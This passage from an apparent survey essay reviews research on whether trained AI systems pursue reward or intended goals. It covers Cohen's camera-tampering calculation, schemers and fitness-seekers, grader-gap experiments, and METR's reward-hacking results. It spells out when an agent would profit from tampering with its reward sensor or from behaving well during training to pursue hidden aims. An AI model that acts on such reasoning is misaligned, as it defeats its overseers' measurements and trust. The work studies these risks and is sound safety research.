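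The third assumption fails for some systems. A chess program could in principle consider the hypothesis that it is on a planet where a computer scores its games and that its reward is whatever the computer records. But "I get reward for winning" is so much simpler that the program would never consider the alternative. An agent whose work requires it to understand cameras, computers and people already has most of what it needs to describe the hypothesis that its reward depends on what is recorded. A better world model therefore makes that hypothesis easier to consider, while people who see proxy-chasing as a mistake about causes would expect the opposite.

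The second assumption can also fail. Cohen has worked on a pessimistic agent that considers many plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the model that predicts the worst result. For any truly novel action, at least one model predicts disaster, so this agent leaves the camera alone. He expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do test, unless someone deliberately builds them not to.

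### What one test is worth

Even a slight suspicion can make a test worthwhile. For example, an agent might have 1,000 steps left and give the camera hypothesis a 10% chance of being true. Honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step. Covering the camera with a paper "1" earns 1 per step if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false.

Covering the camera for one step has an expected reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, which is 0.5 less than a step of honest work. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can earn an extra 0.4 on each of the remaining 999 steps. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.4 × 999, or about 40.

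| Plan | Total if the camera hypothesis is true | Total if it is false | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work honestly throughout | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Cover the camera throughout | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Cover it once, then do whatever pays more | 1,000 | 599.4 | 639.5 |

In general, with N steps left, an honest reward of w and a credence of p in the camera hypothesis, one test is worthwhile when

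pN(1 − w) > (1 − p)w.

With 1,000 steps and an honest reward of 0.6, the agent should test the camera hypothesis if it thinks the hypothesis is more than 0.15% likely. If it had to choose permanently between working and covering the camera, it would need to be 60% sure the hypothesis was true.

The result depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks. At 10% credence, an agent that cares only about its next 13 rewards should not run the test. Cohen accepts that short-sighted agents would not behave as he describes, and proposes building them as one remedy. The test also stops being worthwhile if the chance that people would switch the agent off for touching the camera exceeds about 6%. A clever agent could look for a test that nobody would notice or mind, so Cohen thinks it will usually give up little by experimenting.

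All of this assumes that the agent wants the reward it will receive. An agent that instead wanted the number on the box to be high would go back to work after the same test, as Agent A in the clinic went back to treating patients.

### Reward as a cause of habits

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner denied that training normally makes reward a system's goal. Turner defined a "reward optimizer" by its choices. For example, a reward optimizer that had been rewarded for eating pizza would reliably choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. Turner did not expect even very capable trained systems to choose this way.

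Turner's view rests on the idea that training strengthens whatever inside the network led to actions that scored well. For example, if a robot has an internal pattern that makes it grab any trash in the centre of its view, and grabbing trash earns reward, training strengthens that pattern. The robot doesn't need to know that the reward exists. One of Cohen's interviewers compared this to dog breeding, where someone breeds from the dog in each litter that does best at a task and the dogs never know they are being selected.

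In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to "model-free policy gradient" training, in which a system learns directly which actions to take, without a separate model to predict their consequences. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern Branwen disagreed, arguing that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do make reward the target.

One of Cohen's answers on the podcast Hear This Idea was to stop using the word "reward". An agent that faces a series of new games needs some observation that tells it what to aim for in each, such as the score on the screen. Whatever we call that observation, the agent treats it as information about its goal and can interfere with it. Similarly, a chatbot might take a user's "perfect, that's great" as its sign of success, and could then tamper with what its microphone picks up.

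Another answer was that a system is unlikely to become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it, though Cohen allowed exceptions for narrow systems. He would say that a chess program believes its reward comes from winning, while others would say that it just wants to win. He thought the two descriptions meant the same thing, but he preferred his own because it makes clear that the program needs an enormous built-in bias to end up that way.

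The argument about new games is partly convincing, because an agent that must discover its task as it goes has to watch for clues. But a detective can use fingerprints as evidence without wanting more of them, and would learn nothing from prints the detective had planted. Similarly, an agent could treat a score as evidence of what the players want and disregard a score it had faked. Ordinary training on games gives it no reason to, though, because the score and the reward never differ.

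The interviewers also pointed out that evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet few people try to have as many as possible. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and adapts people only to situations that have actually occurred. Sperm banks, for example, have not existed long enough for people to evolve in response to them. He said a training algorithm with a world model can simulate such a situation in advance and adjust the system for it. He therefore expects better training methods to produce systems that pursue reward more closely than people pursue descendants.

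### The coin and the right-hand wall

A system can also learn to pursue something that is neither the reward nor the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues (2022) showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earned its reward by reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as having learned to run to the right, not to look for the coin.

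This supports Turner's picture, because the agent kept a habit that had earned reward in the past where it no longer did. Cohen sees it as a limit on the agent's ability. He discussed a similar game, with a star in place of the coin, and said a rational agent that found the star on the left would try whichever explanation seemed more likely and change its behaviour if no reward came. He acknowledged that an agent can do this only if it still receives reward after training ends, which he suspected was not true in some of these experiments.

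Langosco and colleagues also put the coin somewhere else in a small share of the training levels, and the agents then made the mistake much less often. Running to the right sometimes earned nothing in these levels, so training favored agents that looked for the coin. The table shows the limits of this remedy. Its last column describes a hypothetical level in which the agent can reach the counter that stores its reward.

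| What the agent pursues | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin elsewhere | Reward counter within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running right | gets the coin | often misses it | ignores the counter |
| The coin | gets the coin | gets the coin | gets the coin, ignores the counter |
| Reward | gets the coin | gets the coin | changes the counter |

Moving the coin distinguishes the agent that runs right from the other two, but it cannot distinguish those two from each other, because reaching the coin always earns reward. Adding levels with a reachable counter would distinguish them, but training would then strengthen the agent that changes the counter. Varied training works well against habits that sometimes fail to earn reward, but it doesn't favour the intended goal over the reward whenever the two conflict.

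### Agents that plan

Turner's note doesn't cover agents that use a world model to plan. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make such agents safe, argues that they too will generally pursue something other than the reward signal. He returned to the subject in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025), a reply to the reinforcement-learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton. Such an agent usually judges its plans with a *value function*, a learned estimate of how good a situation is. Training adjusts the value function to match the reward, but only after the agent has acted. For a completely new plan, the two may disagree, and the agent uses the value function to decide whether to carry the plan out.

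Byrnes uses addictive drugs as an example. The brain's reward system would respond strongly to heroin, but many people refuse to try it because they don't want to become addicts. Some people with an addiction take naltrexone, which blocks the effect of opioids, and so bring their reward system into line with their values. An agent might refuse to cover its camera for a similar reason. It could know that the test would raise its reward and still rate the plan badly. Cohen's calculation of future reward would not change that rating, because the agent judges plans by something else.

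An agent that refuses to pursue the reward signal might stop refusing after a single success. In *Reward button alignment* (Byrnes, 2025), programmers connect the reward to a physical button on a wall and let the agent see them press it. The button press is easy to notice and always comes just before the reward, so the agent learns to want it. Byrnes thinks a few presses would be enough, just as one good meal is enough to send a person back to a restaurant. The programmers could then get a lot of useful work from the agent by promising to press the button, until the agent found a way to take control of it. A commenter doubted that a smart agent would keep such a desire, since people addicted to a drug often wish they did not want it. Byrnes answered that those people have many other desires, and that in his set-up the programmers would have removed the agent's competing ones.

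He also warned that an agent can go badly wrong without touching its reward signal. Silver and Sutton had suggested that a user could ask an agent to "improve my fitness" and the system would calculate the reward from heart rate, sleep and steps. Such an agent might strap the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or it might leave the counter where it is and force the user to exercise for ever.

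### What training selects

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, tried to fit these views into one causal graph. They ask what a pattern inside a network makes the system do in training, and whether those actions lead the training process to keep the pattern. Patterns that cause training to keep them are more likely to influence the finished system.

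Under the model, whether training corrects a proxy depends on whether the proxy is a cause or a consequence of the reward. Training works against tampering with consequences and encourages tampering with causes. Suppose a system wants a high number in the log file where the developers record its rewards. The training procedure calculates the reward, uses it to adjust the network, and writes a copy to the log. While the system cannot edit the log, it can raise the logged number only by earning reward, so training strengthens its motive. Once it discovers how to edit the log, it can raise the number without earning reward, and training no longer strengthens the motive for doing so. Training does strengthen the motive for covering the camera, because the reward used in training is calculated from the camera's input.

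Flawed rewards also put the intended goal at a disadvantage. For example, if a coding system faces ten tests and one of them is wrong, correct code passes nine. A system that cares only about its score will make its code satisfy the faulty test as well, and passes ten. According to Mallen and Shlegeris, three kinds of motivation can do as well as possible under such a reward:

- *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or something else that leads closely to their being kept. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that the reasons for expecting systems to seek reward are also reasons for expecting these close relatives.
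- *Schemers* want something in the long run, such as power, and behave well in training because that helps them get it.
- *Kludges* are bundles of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing a reward model, that together earn a high score.

If all three kinds of system behave the same way in training, their behaviour there cannot reveal which kind a system is, though they may behave very differently once people start using them. Mallen and Shlegeris do not claim that training always finds a best-scoring motive. Many current systems finish training without learning some forms of cheating that would have raised their scores, because they never happened to try them, and much of their behaviour still comes from the human text they learned from first. Developers can look for reward-seekers by credibly offering a system a high reward for doing something harmful and seeing whether it accepts.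 *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) adds that the original essay left out a system's own reflection on what it wants, which might turn out to matter most.

A bundle of narrow motives does badly in unfamiliar tasks, because the system has no motive that suits them. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a mathematical model to explore what follows when developers train a system on many different tasks. On each attempt, the system either reasons about how it will earn reward or relies on skills specific to the task. If it reasons about reward in a fraction q of its attempts, and succeeds with probability a when it does and b when it does not, then

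chance of success = qa + (1 − q)b.

Training raises q while a is greater than b. Practice improves both ways of working, and either can eventually succeed every time, so the outcome depends largely on which is more successful early in training. Reasoning about reward has an advantage when there are many tasks, because a system that learns to do it on one task can use it on others. In the simulations, even systems that rarely reasoned about reward at first learned to do it habitually if the training was diverse enough.

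This result depends on assuming that reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as other skills do. The essay calls several of its other assumptions unrealistic and presents the result as a hypothesis to test. If the hypothesis is correct, the training variety that stopped the CoinRun agent from simply running right could make a more capable system care about its reward.

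The four accounts give different answers about the camera.

| Account | What a more capable system will pursue | Will it cover the camera? |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | The signal that its own tests identify as its reward | Yes, if it can test cheaply and looks far enough ahead |
| Turner, on policy-gradient training | Whatever its training reinforced, which need not be reward | Probably only if this paid off in training |
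| Byrnes, on agents that plan | Things that its experience has linked closely with reward | It may refuse to try, but trying could change what it wants |
| Mallen and Shlegeris | Reward or a close relative, a long-term aim, or a bundle of motives | Training favours it if it raises the reward; later behaviour depends on the motive |

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published an experiment that bears on these predictions. A reward-seeking model pursues the judgement of its grader, the person or program that scores its work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that reward-seeking is hard to measure because such a model behaves identically to one that pursues the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.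 Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed the grader would reward.

They made two copies of a model and trained them further on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact style of Python code, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

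grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader wants them and the leadership does not) − (share when the leadership wants them and the grader does not).

A model that ignores both has a gap of zero, and one that follows the leadership has a negative gap. As a check, they measured the gap for a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. It was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

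The main test used successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-only training run, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run. The gaps stayed small when the documents set other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, against each other. Late in the run, the model's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, it had to promise not to use a restricted tool and could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

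These results count against the idea that training instils only fixed habits, because a fixed habit of writing loops would not reverse when the model's beliefs about its grader changed. They fit the predictions of *Physics of RL* better, and they suggest that a model can use accurate knowledge of its grader to choose to satisfy the grader rather than its developers. But they come from one training run, in which the model gained both reward and ability, and they do not show which gain caused the behavior.

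The model also did not tamper with anything. It did what it thought the grader wanted, which is very different from covering a camera or taking reward without doing the task. Højmark and colleagues also do not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. The distinction matters for safety because *Physics of RL* treats reward-seeking as a precondition for the second motive. Offering a model a high reward for bad behaviour might reveal which motive it has. But *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) describes a model that responds to almost any mention of reward by reasoning at length about what the situation is really testing and what its testers want it to think they want. That reasoning is compatible with nearly any interpretation of the model's goals.

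## 2022 to now: whether knowing the world and human intentions changes what a system pursues

A model that changes its coding style to suit its grader is using accurate knowledge to get a good score. A mathematical result suggests that capable systems must acquire such knowledge. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that any agent that does well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximately correct causal model of that environment. This supports part of the view that proxy-chasing is a mistake about causes, since such an agent could not think that a barometer causes the weather. But the theorem holds whatever the agent is trying to achieve, including a high score.

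### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt describe the environment as a causal graph, with probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision. Its utility depends on that decision and on some of the variables. A change to the environment is an intervention on one or more variables, and it can be random, such as forcing a variable to a new value only if a coin lands heads. The agent is told what the change is but cannot practise under it. Its *regret* is the average utility it loses compared with the best possible decisions in the changed environment.

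Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't run randomized trials on the patients. To make good decisions there, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects various diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms.

If an agent has no regret after every such change, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the whole causal graph upstream of its utility, with all the probabilities. If its regret is small, its decisions give an approximation whose errors shrink in proportion to the regret, though some weak causal links may be missing. The only exceptions to the theorem are finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable affects how widely an outcome varies but never its average.

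*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* explains the intuition that an agent must know how utility depends on its direct causes to control utility under every disturbance. The agent must then know how those causes depend on their own causes, and so on up the causal graph.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Ashton's simulated dog illustrates this if we remove its button and assume it always makes the best decision. When the chance of sunshine is s, going without a coat earns 8s − 8(1 − s) points on average, and wearing one earns 4(1 − s) − 8s. Going without is better when s is above 3/7, or about 43%.

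Suppose an experimenter tells the dog that the air pressure is now fixed at "high", but that with probability q a machine will make it rain anyway. High pressure brings sunshine 90% of the time, so the chance of sunshine is 0.9(1 − q), and the dog puts on its coat once q passes 52.4%. An observer who knows how the dog scores points, but nothing about the weather, can work backwards from this:

chance of sunshine under high pressure = (3/7) / (1 − 0.524) = 0.9.

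The observer can do the same for other interventions, using a machine that makes sunshine where the dog would otherwise wear its coat.

| Intervention | Dog's first choice | What changes its mind | Chance of sunshine this reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure fixed at high | no coat | 52% chance of forced rain | 90% |
| Pressure fixed at low | coat | 37% chance of forced sunshine | 10% |
| Barometer fixed at high | no coat | 14% chance of forced rain | 50% |
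| Barometer fixed at low | no coat | 14% chance of forced rain | 50% |

From the dog's decisions about a coat, the observer has learned that pressure affects the weather and the barometer does not. If the dog were slightly careless and could lose up to 0.28 points per walk, it might change its decision anywhere within one percentage point of the 43% threshold, and the observer's figure of 90% could be off by about two percentage points.

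### Agents that act on their surroundings

Richens and Everitt assumed that their agents' actions do not affect their surroundings, which rules out most of the behaviour in this dispute, such as covering a sensor or editing a record. They expected that others could remove this assumption, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) did so in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. They proved that agents whose actions do affect their surroundings must also learn the causal model if they can adapt to changes, and identified conditions under which the whole model can be recovered from one such agent. They also showed how to use information from that agent to work out the best behaviour for other agents in the same environment.

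A second line of work keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that can follow many different instructions, each a sequence of sub-goals. In the proof, the agent chooses between two tasks. Suppose a robot has a button that opens a door on an unknown share of presses. It can either turn left and then have the door open at most k times in 100 presses, or turn right and then have it open more than k times. A competent robot chooses the task that is more likely to succeed, so if it switches from right to left when k reaches about 30, the button works about 30% of the time.

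Let P be the true probability that an action has a certain result, n the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle, and δ the most it falls short of the best possible success rate, as a fraction of that rate. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an event happens half the time, its probability can be estimated to within 10 percentage points from the behavior of an agent that handles 51 sub-goals perfectly, and to within 14 points from an agent that succeeds only half as often as possible. An agent therefore needs an accurate model to carry out long plans, even if it often fails at them. In an experiment with a small random environment, Richens and colleagues recovered an accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

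An agent that cares only about the next step does not need a model of this kind. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent's behaviour can reveal nothing about the probabilities if the agent is this short-sighted. This gives some support to Cohen's proposal for short-sighted agents, though such an agent might still learn a model.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that randomise their actions and to environments that agents can only partly see. An observer learns less from an agent that randomises, and the proof requires such an agent to succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

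Pursuing new goals takes less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. If two things always change together within a single time step, an agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other, until somebody intervenes on one of them. A system can therefore pursue many different goals in familiar conditions and still have the dog's problem in unfamiliar ones.

### The same model for either goal

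The utility in these proofs can be any quantity. In the clinic described earlier, it could be the patients' health, as it is for Agent A, or the recorded health score, as it is for Agent B. If B keeps the score high under many conditions, such as sicker patients, stricter audits or new record-keeping software, it must know how much treatment and editing each add to the score. Its model must include the patients' health, because health is one of the causes of the score, and B must also know that editing raises the score without making the patients healthier.

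Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best decisions for any utility defined on the same variables. Agent A could use B's model to treat patients as well as possible. Changing the utility would change the agent's actions but not its knowledge.

The theorems therefore support one form of the capability view and count against another. They make it very unlikely that a system could cope with a wide range of circumstances while misunderstanding what causes its target. But they don't suggest that its target would be the one its designers intended. If the target is the measure, a more adaptable system must know more about how to raise the measure without achieving the goal.

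Under these theorems, an agent that never has to cope with audits need not know about them, so a system could be capable enough to do damage and still be ignorant of many causes. The theorems also do not show that ordinary training produces adaptable agents. Richens and Everitt point out that two opposite causal graphs may fit the data equally well, in which case the agent cannot learn from that data which one is right. Richens and colleagues also acknowledge that proving an agent's behaviour contains a model does not establish that the agent uses the model to plan.

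Richens and colleagues hope people will extract these models from capable systems and use them to check whether the systems' plans are safe. The models would be most accurate for agents with long-term goals, which are also the most likely to find ways around a measure. But the method assumes that the observer already knows the agent's goal. An observer can work out the model from the behaviour and the goal, and can often work out the goal from the behaviour and the model, but the owners of the clinic can see only the behaviour.

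### What GPT-4 knew about human values

Human wishes are also part of the world, so a very capable system will presumably learn about them too, as Hibbard and Yudkowsky had agreed. The argument resumed in 2023 because GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released that March, already seemed to know a great deal about human wishes, though it was far from superintelligent.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that Yudkowsky and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, should now think alignment somewhat easier than they had before. Barnett did not accuse them of having predicted that AI would fail to understand human values, and did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values. The claim concerned two separate tasks:

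1. specifying an explicit function that judges how good an outcome is about as well as an average person does;
2. getting an AI system to pursue what that function rates highly.

Barnett argued that all three had expected both tasks to be hard, and that GPT-4 was close to accomplishing the first. People could describe an outcome to GPT-4 and get its judgement of whether the outcome was good, whereas a system that merely understood human values might lie about them or say nothing.

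Part of the evidence was a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*. Mickey tells the broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Soares called this fairly realistic, because the objective Mickey gave the broom left out many things he cared about. Barnett didn't expect near-future systems to fail dramatically at a task like this. He thought the institute had overestimated the difficulty because it expected computers to understand language only shortly before they matched people's general abilities.

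Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He said the complexity of human wishes mattered because all of it had to get into a system's preferences, which was much harder than getting it into the system's predictions. He compared GPT-4's understanding to smooth ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine might well need them, but better bearings are no reason to expect one soon. Barnett answered that the essay had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was arguing against.

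Bensinger said that the broom had the wrong goal, not the wrong beliefs. He took the example to be about how hard it is to define even a simple task so that a powerful optimiser would do it without serious side effects. He conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early, before it could match people in science. But he did not think the institute had ever considered a function like Barnett's an important part of the problem. Barnett responded with a passage from Arbital, a website Yudkowsky contributed to. The passage described a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns the universe's true value, and suggested that having one would probably solve the whole problem.

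Soares objected more specifically that the hard part of specifying values was finding something that would still be good after a powerful system had pursued it as far as it could. He argued that neither a person's answers to moral dilemmas nor GPT-4's provide this. He said he had predicted, in late 2021 or early 2022, that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions, so their success did not surprise him. He also thought that choosing a good target was less than a fifth of the problem, and that most of the difficulty was getting an advanced system to aim at any chosen target, even something as simple as diamonds.

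Barnett was right that developers can now start from a model that already has the relevant concepts, so they do not have to describe happiness in code. This removes an important difficulty that much of the early debate took for granted. Bensinger's 2013 essay assumed that programmers would have to write a system's goals before the system could understand what they meant. One commenter described this older picture as building a machine from parts with no grounding in human values, which would work out those values only when it was too late to use them.

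The Arbital passage doesn't establish quite as much as Barnett wanted, though. It called for a function that gives the true value of any possible universe, while Barnett's function reproduces the judgement of an average person who has read a description. Someone who thinks a powerful optimiser would search for outcomes that fool an average person can consistently want Arbital's function and see little use in Barnett's.

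### Having the function and following it

Barnett suggested that a model's judgements could serve as a good reward model. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked what an agent would then learn to want. It might aim for outcomes that the reward model classes as good, or for those it would class as good if it were working normally. These aims differ only when the agent can tamper with the reward model. Kokotajlo added that the agent might instead want outcomes that really are good for people. This third aim would differ from the other two whenever the reward model made a mistake.

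Soares recalled an argument of Yudkowsky's that raises the same difficulty. A system could test whether its goal is what people value or what they approve of by producing something that looks good but isn't, and seeing whether people rate it highly. People would rate it highly, which would settle the question in favour of approval. This is Cohen's camera test with people in place of the camera, and it too settles the question only for a system that already takes its goal from the ratings.

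The machine-learning researcher David Krueger pointed out that the same system could be safe in one job and dangerous in another. He imagined an AI and a person who share an accurate model of the world but have slightly different values. The AI might never get a chance to act on the difference as a chatbot, but as a robot it would have many more options, including some that are good by its values and bad by the person's. Since both know the world perfectly, the failure comes entirely from what the AI pursues.

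Some participants doubted that knowing and wanting are so separate in a language model. One wrote that GPT-4 is useful because predicting what people want and doing it are nearly the same operation for it. Children may also acquire morals partly by learning to predict how others will react and letting those predictions guide them. Another participant asked what anyone knew about GPT-4's internals that justified saying it merely predicted human preferences without sharing them. That is a fair question, and it applies equally to the claim that GPT-4 does share them.

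Another comment explained why a better understanding of human values might not make a system more likely to adopt them. Training tends to favour the simplest goal that fits the data, and a good world model makes every goal simpler to specify. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra bit of description halves a goal's chances. If the intended goal takes 40 bits to specify within the system's world model, and "whatever people rate highly" takes 30, the proxy is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. A better world model might reduce these figures to 20 bits and 10. The intended goal would then be far easier to specify, but the proxy would still be 1,024 times as likely.

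A system would be more likely to pursue the intended goal if learning more about people simplified that goal more than it simplified rival goals. This is possible because a crude model of people would already contain their ratings but might contain nothing that corresponds to what they really want. Nobody in the discussion had a way to measure how much either kind of goal would be simplified.

### Whether the world corrects wrong goals

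Soares had given a general reason for pessimism in 2022: as a system becomes more capable, its abilities will extend to new situations better than its good behaviour does, because contact with the world corrects false beliefs but not wrong goals. Bensinger repeated the argument in the discussion of Barnett's essay. A system that reasons badly about economics will make bad predictions about it, and probably about much else, but a system can predict economics well without caring about human welfare.

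He gave three illustrations, using a system whose makers want it to fill the universe with diamonds:

- It might really want to calculate digits of pi, and make diamonds only because it believes this will serve its real goal for now. Its makers would see nothing wrong, so nothing would correct it.
- Practice at some video games improves a system's play at others, but it does not make the system care more about diamonds.
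- A system with half the right goal, such as a liking for carbon atoms, is under no pressure to acquire the other half. A system with half the skills it needs has good reason to acquire the rest.

The commenter 1a3orn replied that training corrects goals just as it corrects beliefs. If half the training examples reward the right conduct, a system that behaves wrongly will score worse. Training also pushes against half-right goals, because feedback becomes more detailed as a system improves. For example, a model that learns never to lie will be marked down in the rare cases where its trainers think lying is right, so it will learn the exceptions.

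Both seem to be right, but about different stages. During training, trainers can correct any wrong goal that leads to conduct they recognise as bad. Their feedback misses bad conduct they don't recognise, and it can't correct Bensinger's pi-calculator, which behaves perfectly. False beliefs can also survive training if they never affect the results. After training, however, a system that keeps checking its predictions will keep correcting its beliefs, while those checks give it no reason to change its goals. Agent A in the clinic corrected its false belief because the belief was keeping it from getting something it wanted.

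Pessimists often compare training to evolution, which did not make people try to have as many descendants as possible. Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, thought the comparison misleading. Developers can punish a system for pursuing the wrong thing, and they train the whole network directly, while evolution could only adjust the genes that shape how a brain learns. These differences make training more precise than evolution, but they help less if developers themselves reward the wrong thing.

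The timing of correction may also matter. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the writer Scott Alexander imagines a small child punished for trying to steal a cookie. The child could learn either "never steal" or "don't steal if you'll get caught". Five-year-olds are so bad at judging when they will get caught that the second rule keeps failing, so the child settles on the first and never revises it. Yudkowsky replied, in what he called a facile answer, that Soviet planners had also believed people would become whatever their upbringing rewarded, and had failed to produce a new kind of person.

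Alexander's story reverses Yudkowsky's earlier one about molecular smiley faces, in which a machine behaves well only while it is weak. If a system forms lasting motives before it can exploit the gap between a measure and a goal, its early incompetence could protect the goal. But the same process could make a wrong goal permanent. The protection would also fail if the system, as it grew more capable, worked out again how to get what its training had rewarded.

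### The opposite asymmetry

In 2024 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued the reverse of Soares's claim in his essay *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities*. He argued that it is usually easier to judge an outcome than to bring it about. For example, most people can tell whether a patient has recovered, even if they don't know how to cure one. Language models also absorb a lot of text about what people value, and developers can turn one into a reward model with a small addition to the network. A system that is unsure about some strange outcome can treat it as bad, while uncertainty about how to do something usually means failing to do it.

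The causal theorems offer Millidge some unexpected support. In Richens and Everitt's set-up, when the environment changes, the agent must work out new decisions, which requires an accurate model of everything upstream. Its utility function stays the same. If goals work like this in real systems, a good goal, once learned, should remain good in conditions where the system's skills break down. But a bad goal would last just as well. The set-up also takes the utility function as given, whereas Millidge needs a reason to think that training produces the right one.

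Judging is easier than doing for ordinary outcomes, but this is much less clear for outcomes that a capable system has selected because they score well. The guarded vault and the falling gold scores in OpenAI's experiment both illustrate the problem. Treating strange outcomes as bad would help, provided the system recognised them as strange.

The dispute over evolution continued after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The philosopher William MacAskill criticised the book, Bensinger replied, and MacAskill responded. Harms, in *Max Harms's Shortform*, agreed with MacAskill that the analogy with evolution is informative in some ways but of limited value. The most basic difference, in his view, is that developers are trying to do something and evolution was not. Developers can also start again if they notice in time that a system has picked up the wrong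 goal.

By then some of the disagreement had shifted from whether a system would have the right goal to how close to right that goal has to be. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that systems with alien motivations might still be reliable enough for real use, even outside their training conditions. This is a more hopeful view than Yudkowsky and Soares's. But the paper also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to keep a system smarter than people from seeking power over them, and recommends that anyone who has to do so with an early generation of systems move quickly to another approach.

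## 2022 to now: what trained systems do when they know what was asked

The debate about GPT-4 established that a model can judge outcomes much as people do, as Barnett argued, but not that it will act on those judgements. Researchers can test this fairly directly by giving a system a task that has a shortcut to a high score, telling it plainly what they want and that the shortcut is no substitute, and seeing whether it takes the shortcut anyway.

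In the clinic described earlier, Agent A would stop editing records if somebody it trusted explained that this doesn't heal anyone. The same explanation would give Agent B, which wants a high score, no reason to stop. A plain instruction should therefore reduce capability failures but leave targeting failures mostly unchanged.

The test is more informative when the cheating continues than when it stops, because it can stop for several reasons. B would also obey a rule that came with a penalty, such as a warning that edited records will score zero. A system may also have learned to value following instructions alongside scoring well, so that a clear rule is enough to change its behavior. Or a system may know exactly what a shortcut does but wrongly think that nobody would mind, a mistake that neither agent makes and that an instruction can correct.

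### Agents that nobody could instruct

The first systematic experiments used agents that did not understand language. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin treatment for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each flawed reward and measured the results with the true reward. They also varied the size of the agents' neural networks by factors of 100 to 10,000.

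In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true reward was for short commutes, but the agent's reward was for high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. For example, if 19 cars travel at 100 km/h and one stands still, the average speed is 95 km/h, which is higher than if all 20 travelled at 90, even though the stopped car never finishes its commute.

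| Simulation | Flawed rewards tested | True reward fell | Fell abruptly as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID response | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin treatment | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Longer training, finer control and better observations could also lower the true reward. The abrupt drops are the most worrying result, because someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of them. But in four of the nine cases the true reward did not fall. In one version of Riverraid, for example, the agent was rewarded for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks flew better, survived longer and also scored more points in the ordinary game.

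Commutes got worse under the large networks in the traffic simulation because those networks controlled traffic better than the small ones did. The experiment supports the view that capability makes a targeting failure worse, at least for an agent guided only by a flawed reward. A language model has much more guidance because people can tell it what they want.

### Asking models not to cheat

In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that leading models were gaming the programs that scored their work. It also tried adding various instructions to a task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results.

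| What METR added to the task | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| "Please do not cheat." | 80% |
| "Please do not reward hack." | 70% |
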